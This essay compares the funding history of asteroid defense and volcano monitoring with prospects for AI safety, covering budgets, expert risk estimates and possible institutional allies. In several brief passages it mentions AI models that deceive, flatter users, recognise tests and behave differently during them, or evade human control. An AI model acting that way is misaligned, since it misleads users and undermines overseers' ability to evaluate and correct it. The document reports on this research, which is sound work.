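Large volcanic eruptions are a useful comparison because preparing for them is also cheap. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, volcanologist Michael Cassidy and Cambridge global-risk researcher Lara Mani argued that governments pay far too little attention to them. Ice cores suggest a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years, according to the University of Cambridge's account of the article. Mani compares its climate effects to those of a 1-kilometer asteroid and says it is hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid or comet impact.

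The comparison probably exaggerates how deadly such an eruption would be. The last one, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about a degree, which led to famine and epidemics. That was terrible, but it killed nowhere near a quarter of humanity. Even so, a one-in-six chance of 100,000 deaths means an expected 17,000 or so deaths per century, slightly more than Newberry's figures give for the undiscovered large asteroids. The world now has eight times as many people as in 1815. If the local deaths grew in proportion, the expected toll would be over 130,000, before counting any famine. Cassidy and Mani's *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions* also cites estimates by Ord and others that volcanoes pose 100 times the existential risk of asteroids and comets combined.

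The United States spends similar amounts on everyday work on volcanoes and asteroids. Congress gave the US Geological Survey's Volcano Hazards Program $33.3 million for fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning System*, and NASA's base program for asteroids received $41.0 million in 2024. Cassidy told Gammon (2022), in *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*, that volcanoes get "next to nothing", which is too strong for the United States. Asteroids get far more in total only because NASA also builds spacecraft for them. Volcanologists have wanted a satellite of their own for more than twenty years.

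Cassidy's complaint is much fairer worldwide. He writes in ScienceAlert that scientists monitor fewer than half of active volcanoes and have published more studies of Mount Etna in Italy than of all 160 volcanoes in Indonesia, the Philippines and Vanuatu. He and his colleagues founded a charity, the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, to coordinate preparation. They report in their announcement, *Introducing*, that they raised just over £92,000 in money and donated services.

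The American volcano program has several features that might seem to explain the growth of planetary defense: scientists arguing for it, a legal mandate, a concrete list of tasks, a low price and no industry that profits from eruptions. In 2005, the same year that Congress ordered the 140-meter asteroid survey, the Geological Survey reported that many of the country's most dangerous volcanoes had too few instruments. In 2019 Congress passed a law establishing a national warning system. The Geological Survey chose 34 volcanoes for better monitoring and estimated the cost at $55 million over five years.

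Congress authorized the $55 million but never provided all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025). After the 2018 eruption of Kīlauea damaged the observatory in Hawaii, Congress provided $73.4 million to repair the monitoring network and build new facilities. One eruption led to more funding than the whole five-year plan called for, which is much closer to the panic-neglect cycle than anything in the asteroid budget.

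A small budget did not protect volcano monitoring from proposed cuts either. For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed cutting the Survey's natural hazards work by 32%, from $200.1 million to $136.5 million, with reductions in every program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)* (2026). The previous year's request proposed cutting the base asteroid program by only 7%.

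The American volcano program most clearly lacks an institutional ally. No other organization needs more seismometers on volcanoes for its own purposes, the way NASA's human spaceflight program needed asteroids. This one comparison doesn't prove that an ally would have brought the money, but the program's other advantages make the lack of an ally a more plausible explanation than a weak scientific case or a high price.

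Volcano research outside the United States also has no agency with a reason to cover the whole world. An asteroid could hit anywhere, so NASA protects Americans by searching the entire sky. Instruments on an Indonesian volcano mainly protect Indonesians, even though a huge eruption there could ruin harvests on other continents. WMO's *Advancing Early Warnings for Volcanic Hazards* describes monitoring as fragile in many regions, especially in small island states and the least-developed countries, where it may be unclear which institution is responsible. Progress is also harder to measure, because scientists know where only a handful of the 97 large eruptions of the past 60,000 years took place and so can't say what share of the dangerous volcanoes they have identified.

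The committee that advises the American volcano warning system wrote that the system's 24-hour watch office and research grants still had no funding (NVEWSAC, 2025). By December 2025, the House had passed a bill to authorize $55 million again.

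## How the risk from AI differs from the risk from asteroids

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes research on making the systems do what people want, tests for dangerous abilities, and rules for the companies that build them. Advocates who hope it can grow the way planetary defense did are relying on an argument from analogy with four premises:

1. Funding for asteroid protection grew without a disaster to trigger it.
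2. Certain features caused the growth, such as an institutional ally and a measurable goal.
3. AI safety can have those features too.
4. No difference between the two risks would stop the features from bringing in money.

If all four premises are true, AI safety can be funded without a catastrophe happening first. The budget record supports the first premise well and the second only in part. The fourth allows the two risks to differ, as long as the differences don't change what governments are willing to pay for.

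### Tegmark's asteroid

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity would presumably rush to deflect it. Yet half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, he wrote, and the most influential responses were denial, mockery and resignation.

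Tegmark's essay borrows from *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but lose out to celebrity gossip and lobbyists. He uses the asteroid comparison to answer a series of objections. To people who think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, he replies that nobody would keep quiet about an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

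His survey figure may be high. Another survey, in 2023, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Half the researchers gave at least 5%, which would still be alarming for an asteroid.

In *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Tegmark that until someone had a halfway credible design for such a system, "we are discussing the sex of angels". He added that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make it safe, and so nobody would deploy it. The first point is weaker now. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, reported that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI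 research. The second point assumes that companies will recognize an unsafe system and hold it back even if a competitor might not.

Tegmark was arguing about urgency, and his comparison assumes an asteroid that astronomers have already found on its way to Earth. NASA has never dealt with such an asteroid, and planetary defense was funded without one, so the comparison is little help in deciding whether AI safety can follow the same path.

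### How far the experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat asteroids as an exception among the risks that could end humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often the large ones happen. There are no past AI catastrophes to count and no agreed theory for calculating the odds, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published estimates of AI risk are guesses.

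The estimates vary. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting things like elections and wars. It surveyed another panel in May and June 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. The table also includes the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

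| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date given | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

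The rows cover different outcomes, so they aren't directly comparable. Medians also leave out most of the disagreement. Among the AI experts of 2022, a quarter put the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known researchers whose estimates range from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". Other researchers backed the warning, including Paul Christiano, who said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

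Asteroid experts disagree by a factor of about two on how often 140-meter objects hit Earth, and by a factor of about ten for the smallest objects. But when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12% (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*), a difference of more than a factor of 160.

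More evidence may not close the gap. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why with the standard rule for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under another. New sightings of the asteroid 2024 YR4 fitted some orbits far better than others, so everyone had to accept that it would miss Earth. Suppose one person gives odds of 1 to 4 that AI will cause a catastrophe, another gives 1 to 999, and a year passes without one. If such a year was equally likely under both theories, the ratio is 1 and neither person has reason to change their odds.

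A commenter objected that aliens whose planet had never been hit could still work out what an approaching meteor would do, and that the world is full of evidence about algorithms and economics. The author replied that the aliens would agree on how gravity works, whereas people arguing about AI disagree on the mechanism itself. That seems to explain why the debate moves so slowly. But a ratio of exactly 1 is too pessimistic, because experiments on whether AI systems evade human control should count as some evidence. The author proposes that both sides agree in advance on which warning signs would count.

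It is also hard to tell who is good at forecasting extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that forecasts still show who predicts AI progress accurately. That information is useful, but someone who predicts next year's models accurately can still be wrong about extinction.

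All this makes it easier for an official to dismiss the risk. Still, the skeptics' 0.12% is about 140 times the chance Ord gives for a large asteroid hitting Earth in the next century. Even the lowest of these group estimates, if taken seriously, is a reason to spend more on AI than on asteroids, though Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the low numbers along with the high ones. Agreement about the odds also did little for asteroid funding, since NASA's search budget stayed flat until 2010.

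### A danger that changes every few months

Stone notes in a 2025 post about asteroid mining that asteroids' natural orbits are regular enough to predict for a century or more. An asteroid cataloged in 1998 still counts toward survey completeness today, so even a poorly funded search makes lasting progress.

AI systems can become much more capable within months. The research organization METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they would take a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when its survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published results for a new Anthropic model on May 8, while the survey was still open. By December, the best models often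 finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

Officials therefore learn little about a new model from a safety test of its predecessor. Researchers can build up methods and knowledge, but they can't report, as asteroid advocates could, that they have checked 45% of the dangerous objects and need money for the rest.

The speed of AI progress makes delay harder to excuse. In the 2026 survey, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% (about 1 in 1,250) if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The chance that an undiscovered 140-meter asteroid would hit Earth during NEO Surveyor's two-year delay was lower still, about 1 in 18,000, and the impact would have done far less damage than an AI catastrophe.

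But rapid AI progress could also mean that money for safety comes too late, even if the same features work just as well to attract it. Asteroid advocates never had this problem. Twenty years passed between the House's first instruction to NASA in 1990 and the White House's first large budget request, and the delay probably did no harm because no dangerous asteroid happened to arrive.

### Who profits, and whom the rules restrain

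No company makes money when an asteroid hits Earth, but AI companies make money from the systems that pose the risk, and they can lobby against rules that would cost them. Tegmark thinks it is logical for AI companies to fear regulation and for AI researchers to fear losing funding. He says most AI researchers, including those who work on safety, get money from large technology companies, either directly or through nonprofits funded by technology philanthropists.

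AI may also bring benefits that an asteroid would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building very advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die if nothing changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, answered with a mocking parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality", in which people welcome an incoming asteroid because they expect it to make them immortal. Whether or not the parable is fair to Bostrom, officials will find it harder to slow AI than to fund a telescope. Slowing AI might delay a cure or reduce jobs and profits, while funding a telescope takes nothing away from voters.

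AI fits Downs's criteria for the cycle of alarm and lost interest much better than asteroids do, because it arguably benefits both most people and a powerful minority.

Some AI safety measures restrict what companies and countries can do, whereas tracking asteroids restricts no one. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension lasted less than three weeks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed just before the suspension, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

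The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. NASA could begin looking for asteroids without a treaty, because one agency could protect the whole world by itself and no rival gained anything when it did.

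The disagreement over probabilities also matters more when a policy requires restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the limits burden some people much more than others. This is a strong argument against banning a product because of a probability nobody can justify, but a weak one against paying for research, which governments routinely fund without knowing what it will find.

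The fourth premise is therefore much more plausible for some AI safety work than for the rest. Research and most testing cost companies little, so a government could pay for them much as it paid for asteroid surveys. Rules that delay a profitable product will meet organized opposition, and the history of planetary defense offers almost no guidance on overcoming it, because the asteroid program's main opponents were NASA managers and scientists who wanted the money for other missions.

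### Warnings, voters and money

Asteroid advocates had very few harmful events to point to, whereas AI produces them constantly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, holds more than 1,600 cases of alleged harm or near harm, according to Shendruk. In one case, early in 2026, a driverless car struck a child in California. In another, scammers used faked video of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million.

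The number of reports is rising, but volunteers submit them by hand and mostly find cases already public, so the trend is a rough guide at best. A more basic problem is that the incidents are weaker warnings than the Chelyabinsk explosion, which was a small version of the disaster that asteroid scientists feared. A car accident or a scam isn't a small version of humans losing control of AI, and it may lead to money for road safety or fraud prevention rather than AI safety. Shendruk cites the incidents to argue that people should worry less about extinction and more about present harm.

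A larger event could change that. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly one in three by then. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Some forecasters thought such warnings would push governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

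A triggering disaster like that might well bring in more money than any amount of patient advocacy, but AI safety would then risk the same cycle of panic and neglect as pandemic preparedness. The more likely a serious AI accident is, the less AI safety will resemble planetary defense.

Public concern is also stronger than it ever was for asteroids. In a poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could do so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

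Polls also showed public support for asteroid defense, but that support led to very little funding. Concern about AI is more likely than concern about asteroids to affect how people vote, because people use AI and worry about losing their jobs to it. But a politician can respond to that worry by helping workers, without spending anything on catastrophic risk.

AI safety also has wealthy funders. The astronomers relied on small grants and donations, but AI companies employ their own safety researchers, including the one at Anthropic who gave the 10% warning. The companies' money makes it much easier to start work without waiting for Congress. It also gives them a say in what the researchers study, and a company is more likely to pay for research than for a campaign to restrict its products.

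### The power to aim an asteroid

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. They put the chance of an impact devastating civilization through natural causes at one in a few thousand per century. They wrote that the chance of a dictator, a fanatic or a careless technician causing such an impact was unknown, but probably much higher.

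Sagan and Ostro had worked out an example with two other scientists. The asteroid 1991 OA will pass near Earth's orbit in 2070, and nuclear explosions totaling about 60 megatons could steer it into Earth. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids a kilometer across, and only about one of these a century would come close enough to steer. If a survey found nearly all of the 2,000 thought to exist, one might come close enough within a few years. So even the survey, which Sagan and Ostro supported, would make it more practical to use an asteroid as a weapon.

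They recommended surveying the sky right away and developing deflection only if the survey found a threatening asteroid. Astronomers would probably have decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk.

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, published by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, traces the worry back to a 1964 book and gives several reasons to think Sagan exaggerated it:

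- Aiming is harder than deflecting. A defender can send the asteroid anywhere except Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target.
- Asteroids are slow weapons. Analysts at RAND, a research institute, found that even in the best case an attack would take months, and by then the political situation might have changed or the defender might have pushed the asteroid away again.
- Any country able to do it could build cheaper and faster weapons, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons easier.

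Sagan and Ostro conceded that aiming an asteroid at Earth is harder than deflecting one away, though they didn't think the difference was enormous. DART's result supports the critics, at least for now. A push like DART's would move a small asteroid a few thousand kilometers at most over ten years, so it could steer one into Earth only if it was already going to miss by very little.

Accidents may be a more realistic worry than attacks. Stone points out that several companies want to mine near-Earth asteroids and could alter their orbits by landing on them, removing material or colliding with them. Each change would probably be tiny, but if a company kept it secret, the official orbit would be wrong.

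NASA didn't follow Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait. It tested deflection in 2022, when no known asteroid threatened Earth, though it used a small spacecraft rather than the nuclear explosives they feared most. Their warning doesn't seem to have reduced funding for planetary defense much.

AI safety research has a similar problem. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and can help a company build a more powerful system. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same drawback. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who signed the July 2026 statement, wrote that two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. A developer could use tests like these to train an AI agent to be better at hacking.

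The replies to Sagan don't help much with AI. Turning an asteroid into a weapon takes extra skill, months of waiting and a wish to do harm, but a company can use a safety method to build a stronger AI system almost immediately, without meaning any harm. The advice to wait doesn't apply to AI either, because it depended on having decades of warning.

This overlap helps with funding, however. The asteroid search got its first large funding increases when its results were useful to human spaceflight, and AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for safety research that improves their products. They have much less reason to pay for research that might show a product is too dangerous to sell, so that work will depend more on governments and independent donors.

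## Which features AI safety could copy

Companies have little reason to pay for tests that could keep their own products off the market, so governments do some of the testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines advanced AI models before release and pays for outside research. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had three names since 2024: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (from June 2025), and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

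No disaster triggered AISI's funding. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI was advancing surprisingly fast. Sunak announced the institute that November, and two later prime ministers have kept it. But AI has been in the news throughout, so nobody knows whether the funding would last if attention faded.

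### Small budgets beside a rich industry

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. The table compares both with NASA's spending on asteroids, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Program | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
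| NASA planetary defense, 2008 | 3.3 |
| NASA planetary defense, 2011 | 7.8 |
| CAISSI, 2026 | 10 |
| NASA planetary defense, 2012 | 20.4 |
| CAISSI, White House request for 2027 | 28 |
| NASA base program, 2024 | 41.0 |
| AISI | About 88 |
| NASA planetary defense, 2024, including NEO Surveyor | 296.7 |

CAISI's funding is roughly where the asteroid search's was in 2011, just before the search got its first big increase. AISI has about twice as much money as NASA's base program, and in October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

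Spending by companies and philanthropists is harder to add up, partly because a company can count the same work as safety or as product development. One partial figure is the £27 million that the Alignment Project had raised by February 2026, when it had chosen its first 60 projects (AI Security Institute, 2026). Greenberg reports that this research fund brings together governments, companies and philanthropists. OpenAI and Anthropic have separately offered a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million worth of free use of their models. This probably costs them much less to provide, but at face value it is three times AISI's yearly budget.

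As AI companies get richer, governments find it harder to keep their researchers, a problem that asteroid astronomers never had. Apart from its senior leaders, AISI pays its staff at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Even at AISI's top rate, CAISI's whole budget would employ only about 50 people, with nothing left for computers or offices. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion in early 2023.

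Nobody can say what a life saved by AI safety work costs, but we can work out how little a program would have to achieve to be worth its price. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year until 2100, or $7.4 billion in all. The group of skeptics about AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected toll is

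0.0012 × 8 billion = 9.6 million deaths

At $9 million per life, preventing all of these deaths would be worth about $86 trillion, so the program would pay for itself if it removed one part in 12,000 of the risk. That threshold seems very low, but a badly chosen program could still miss it, or even add to the risk by helping companies build stronger systems sooner.

A draft bill in Congress would authorize $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Even if the bill passes, CAISSI may not receive the full amount, since volcanologists never received all of the $55 million that Congress authorized for them.

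### Researchers who know the companies from inside

Unlike asteroid researchers, many AI safety researchers work, or used to work, for the companies whose systems they study. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI.

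Governments need these people because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The think tank IFP says officials rarely get briefings on the most advanced AI, and that these tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Astronomers never had this problem, since anyone with a telescope can look at the sky.

Even AISI may have less access than it would like. It says it has "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but The New York Times reports that its researchers aren't told how companies train and create the leading ones. Perhaps companies share some methods and withhold the details. AISI can't make them share more, because it has no regulatory power.

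People also interpret a warning differently when it comes from a company's employee. Nobody was paying Clark Chapman to study impacts when he warned about them. An AI company's employee who warns of catastrophe may be putting the company's profits at risk or telling investors how powerful its product is. Officials can't easily tell which, and the employee may be sincere in both cases. Government institutes and universities are useful partly because their researchers have less to gain either way.

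A program also gains defenders when people outside it depend on its money. NASA's many asteroid grants probably helped its search survive the end of the capture mission, and the Alignment Project's 60 grants could do the same for AISI. CAISI has fewer such defenders because, according to NIST, it does much of its work in small in-house teams, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. Grants to universities around the country would give more members of Congress a reason to defend it, but on $10 million a year it would have to cut some of its testing to pay for them.

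### Looking for a goal like 90%

NASA's survey goal had a numerical target, a deadline, results that outsiders could check and an estimate of how many asteroids there were to find. Several kinds of AI safety work have some of these features, though none has a deadline set in law.

| Candidate | Number so far | Can outsiders check it? | Is there a known total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proofs about software | 123 libraries | Yes | Yes, if someone fixes a list |
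| Reducing failures in AI models | 10 kinds of failure | Partly | No |
| Government tests before release | 5 companies with US agreements | Hardly | Yes, for released models |
| Flaws found by attacking AI systems | 62,000 in one exercise | Seldom | No |

The machine-checked proofs come closest to an asteroid survey. Anthropic (2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reported that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, or code that many programs reuse. Each proof shows that the code can't fail in some precisely stated way, and a separate program checks every step. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This kind of work used to be so slow that verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

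A government could list the 1,000 most widely used open-source libraries and ask for proofs of memory safety for 90% of them by 2030. The total would be known exactly, anyone could rerun the proofs, and Anthropic's 123 libraries would make up at most 12% of the list. But progress would be less permanent than in astronomy, because someone has to update the proof when programmers change the code.

The bigger drawback is that this goal would measure the security of ordinary software. More secure software would help with AI safety indirectly, by making it harder for AI agents to break into other systems or out of a test environment, but it wouldn't show that the agents themselves are safe. A proof needs an exact statement of what a program must do, and nobody knows how to write one for honesty.

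*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked as safety researchers. They reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A government could use these measurements to set a target, such as cutting each failure by 90%.

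But people already knew how to measure these ten failures, and nobody knows how many others there are. Success on small models also may not carry over to large ones. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI says there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems.

Observing an asteroid also doesn't change its behavior. AISI is studying whether AI models recognize tests and behave differently during them. If they do, a falling failure rate could mean that a model has become safer, or only that it has become better at recognizing tests.

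Testing before release would be easy to count. In May 2026 CAISSI's predecessor, which already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CallSphere's *CAISI Adds Google, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). Congress could require tests of every new model above some level of ability, and the total would be the number of such models released that year. However, this would measure effort rather than results, because a government could test every model without getting any fixed, just as a telescope can be open every night and find nothing. The count would also miss models that companies use internally, even though some of the worst recent incidents happened before release, while companies were testing their own systems.

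Outsiders can't check much of this work. The American center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. AISI publishes more, but shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full report on how to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot would help others do the same. But a list of the models tested, with the dates and the number of serious problems fixed, would reveal very little to an attacker. It would cost almost nothing and give the two institutes something to report every year.

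Some results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) count the flaws found but don't estimate the total. The institute reports that attacks on AI agents in one exercise revealed 62,000 vulnerabilities. Without knowing how many remain, it is hard to say whether that is most of them or almost none. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests that many remain.

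The method astronomers use to estimate unseen asteroids might help a little. Suppose two teams attack the same model separately. One finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same. The estimated total is

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the teams have found 80 different flaws, or 80% of the estimated total. As with asteroids, this percentage is probably too high, because both teams find the easy flaws first. Flaws are also much harder to count than asteroids, since slightly different wordings of the same trick could count as one flaw or a thousand. The count has to start again with every new model. Still, an official would learn more from two teams working separately than from one team that reports a very large number of flaws.

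The AI Security Institute also measures how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Other researchers could repeat this measurement, but it tracks how the danger is changing, not what the institute has achieved. The asteroid equivalent is the rate of impacts, which astronomers never promised to lower.

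The research that matters most may be the hardest to turn into a target, because even experts struggle to predict which of it will be good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the standard error of the 60% figure is about five percentage points, so the best model did only slightly better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near or below chance.

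The human figure is more worrying for a budget official, because if a knowledgeable reviewer disagrees with the experts on nearly a quarter of pairs, a lot of money will go to weaker proposals. Asteroid surveys were much easier to compare, because astronomers could simulate how many objects a proposed telescope would find.

### Allies and what they want

Dreier's main lesson from planetary defense is that money came when the work helped a stronger program with its own problem. CAISI may soon gain funding the same way. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the White House asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by 14%. Asteroid observations got similar treatment in fiscal 2014.

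The stated reason for CAISSI's funding increase is to speed up AI innovation and secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", so safety's ally here is economic policy. The center would study Chinese models and test AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, all of which matter for safety. The budget slides don't mention the danger of people losing control of an AI system.

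CAISI has champions too. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Representative Jay Obernolte that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. In June the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That committee doesn't control appropriations, which is why George Brown's support brought the asteroid search little money. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), other advocates asked the leaders of the appropriations committee to give priority to NIST's work, including its AI testing. Congress funds NIST through the same bill as NASA, and in early December it still hadn't settled the amount for 2027.

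Cybersecurity is probably the most natural ally, because security officials already need to know what AI can do for hackers. In recent tests, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled person, who needs about 20 hours. In Britain, AISI's extra £120 million was part of a package that also included £60 million for a "cyber shield" and £70 million for a center to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package with security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. These incidents were focusing events, much as near misses were for asteroids.

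Security agencies can lose money as well, and a weakened agency can't support anyone else's program. The White House proposed cutting the budget of the main American civilian cybersecurity agency by $707 million for fiscal 2027, though the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk.

Both institutes have already moved toward security. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, to reflect a broader mandate covering both safety and security, according to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The American center dropped "safety" from its name a few months later, and the commerce secretary said it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google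 DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Losing control of a future system isn't demonstrable in that sense until it has started to happen. The renaming changed less in Britain, where the institute still studies whether AI systems could evade human control.

The military has far more money. The American center has worked with national security agencies since 2024, when it set up a joint task force on testing AI (NIST, 2024). Armed forces need AI that follows orders and can't be hijacked, so they could pay for a lot of useful research on reliability. But the Pentagon's AI office describes its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). An office with that mission has little reason to fund work that slows AI down, and it may keep its research secret. The military would also count a perfectly obedient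 weapon as a success, though other people might reasonably doubt that it was safe.

AI companies make good allies for work on reliability. Customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files, so a company would pay to reduce most of Chen Yueh-Han's ten failures anyway. Companies also seem happy to support government testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money, and companies submit their models voluntarily, an arrangement that lasts as long as the tests are useful to them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as "industry's primary point of contact" in government, and an office with that role would find it awkward to tell a company not to release a product.

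Standards are a slower route. NIST develops voluntary guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems, and these could become part of contracts and insurance policies. The work would then have users who wanted it to continue, even if they didn't care about catastrophe. But a standard can cover only what people know how to measure, so this route would again favor security and reliability.

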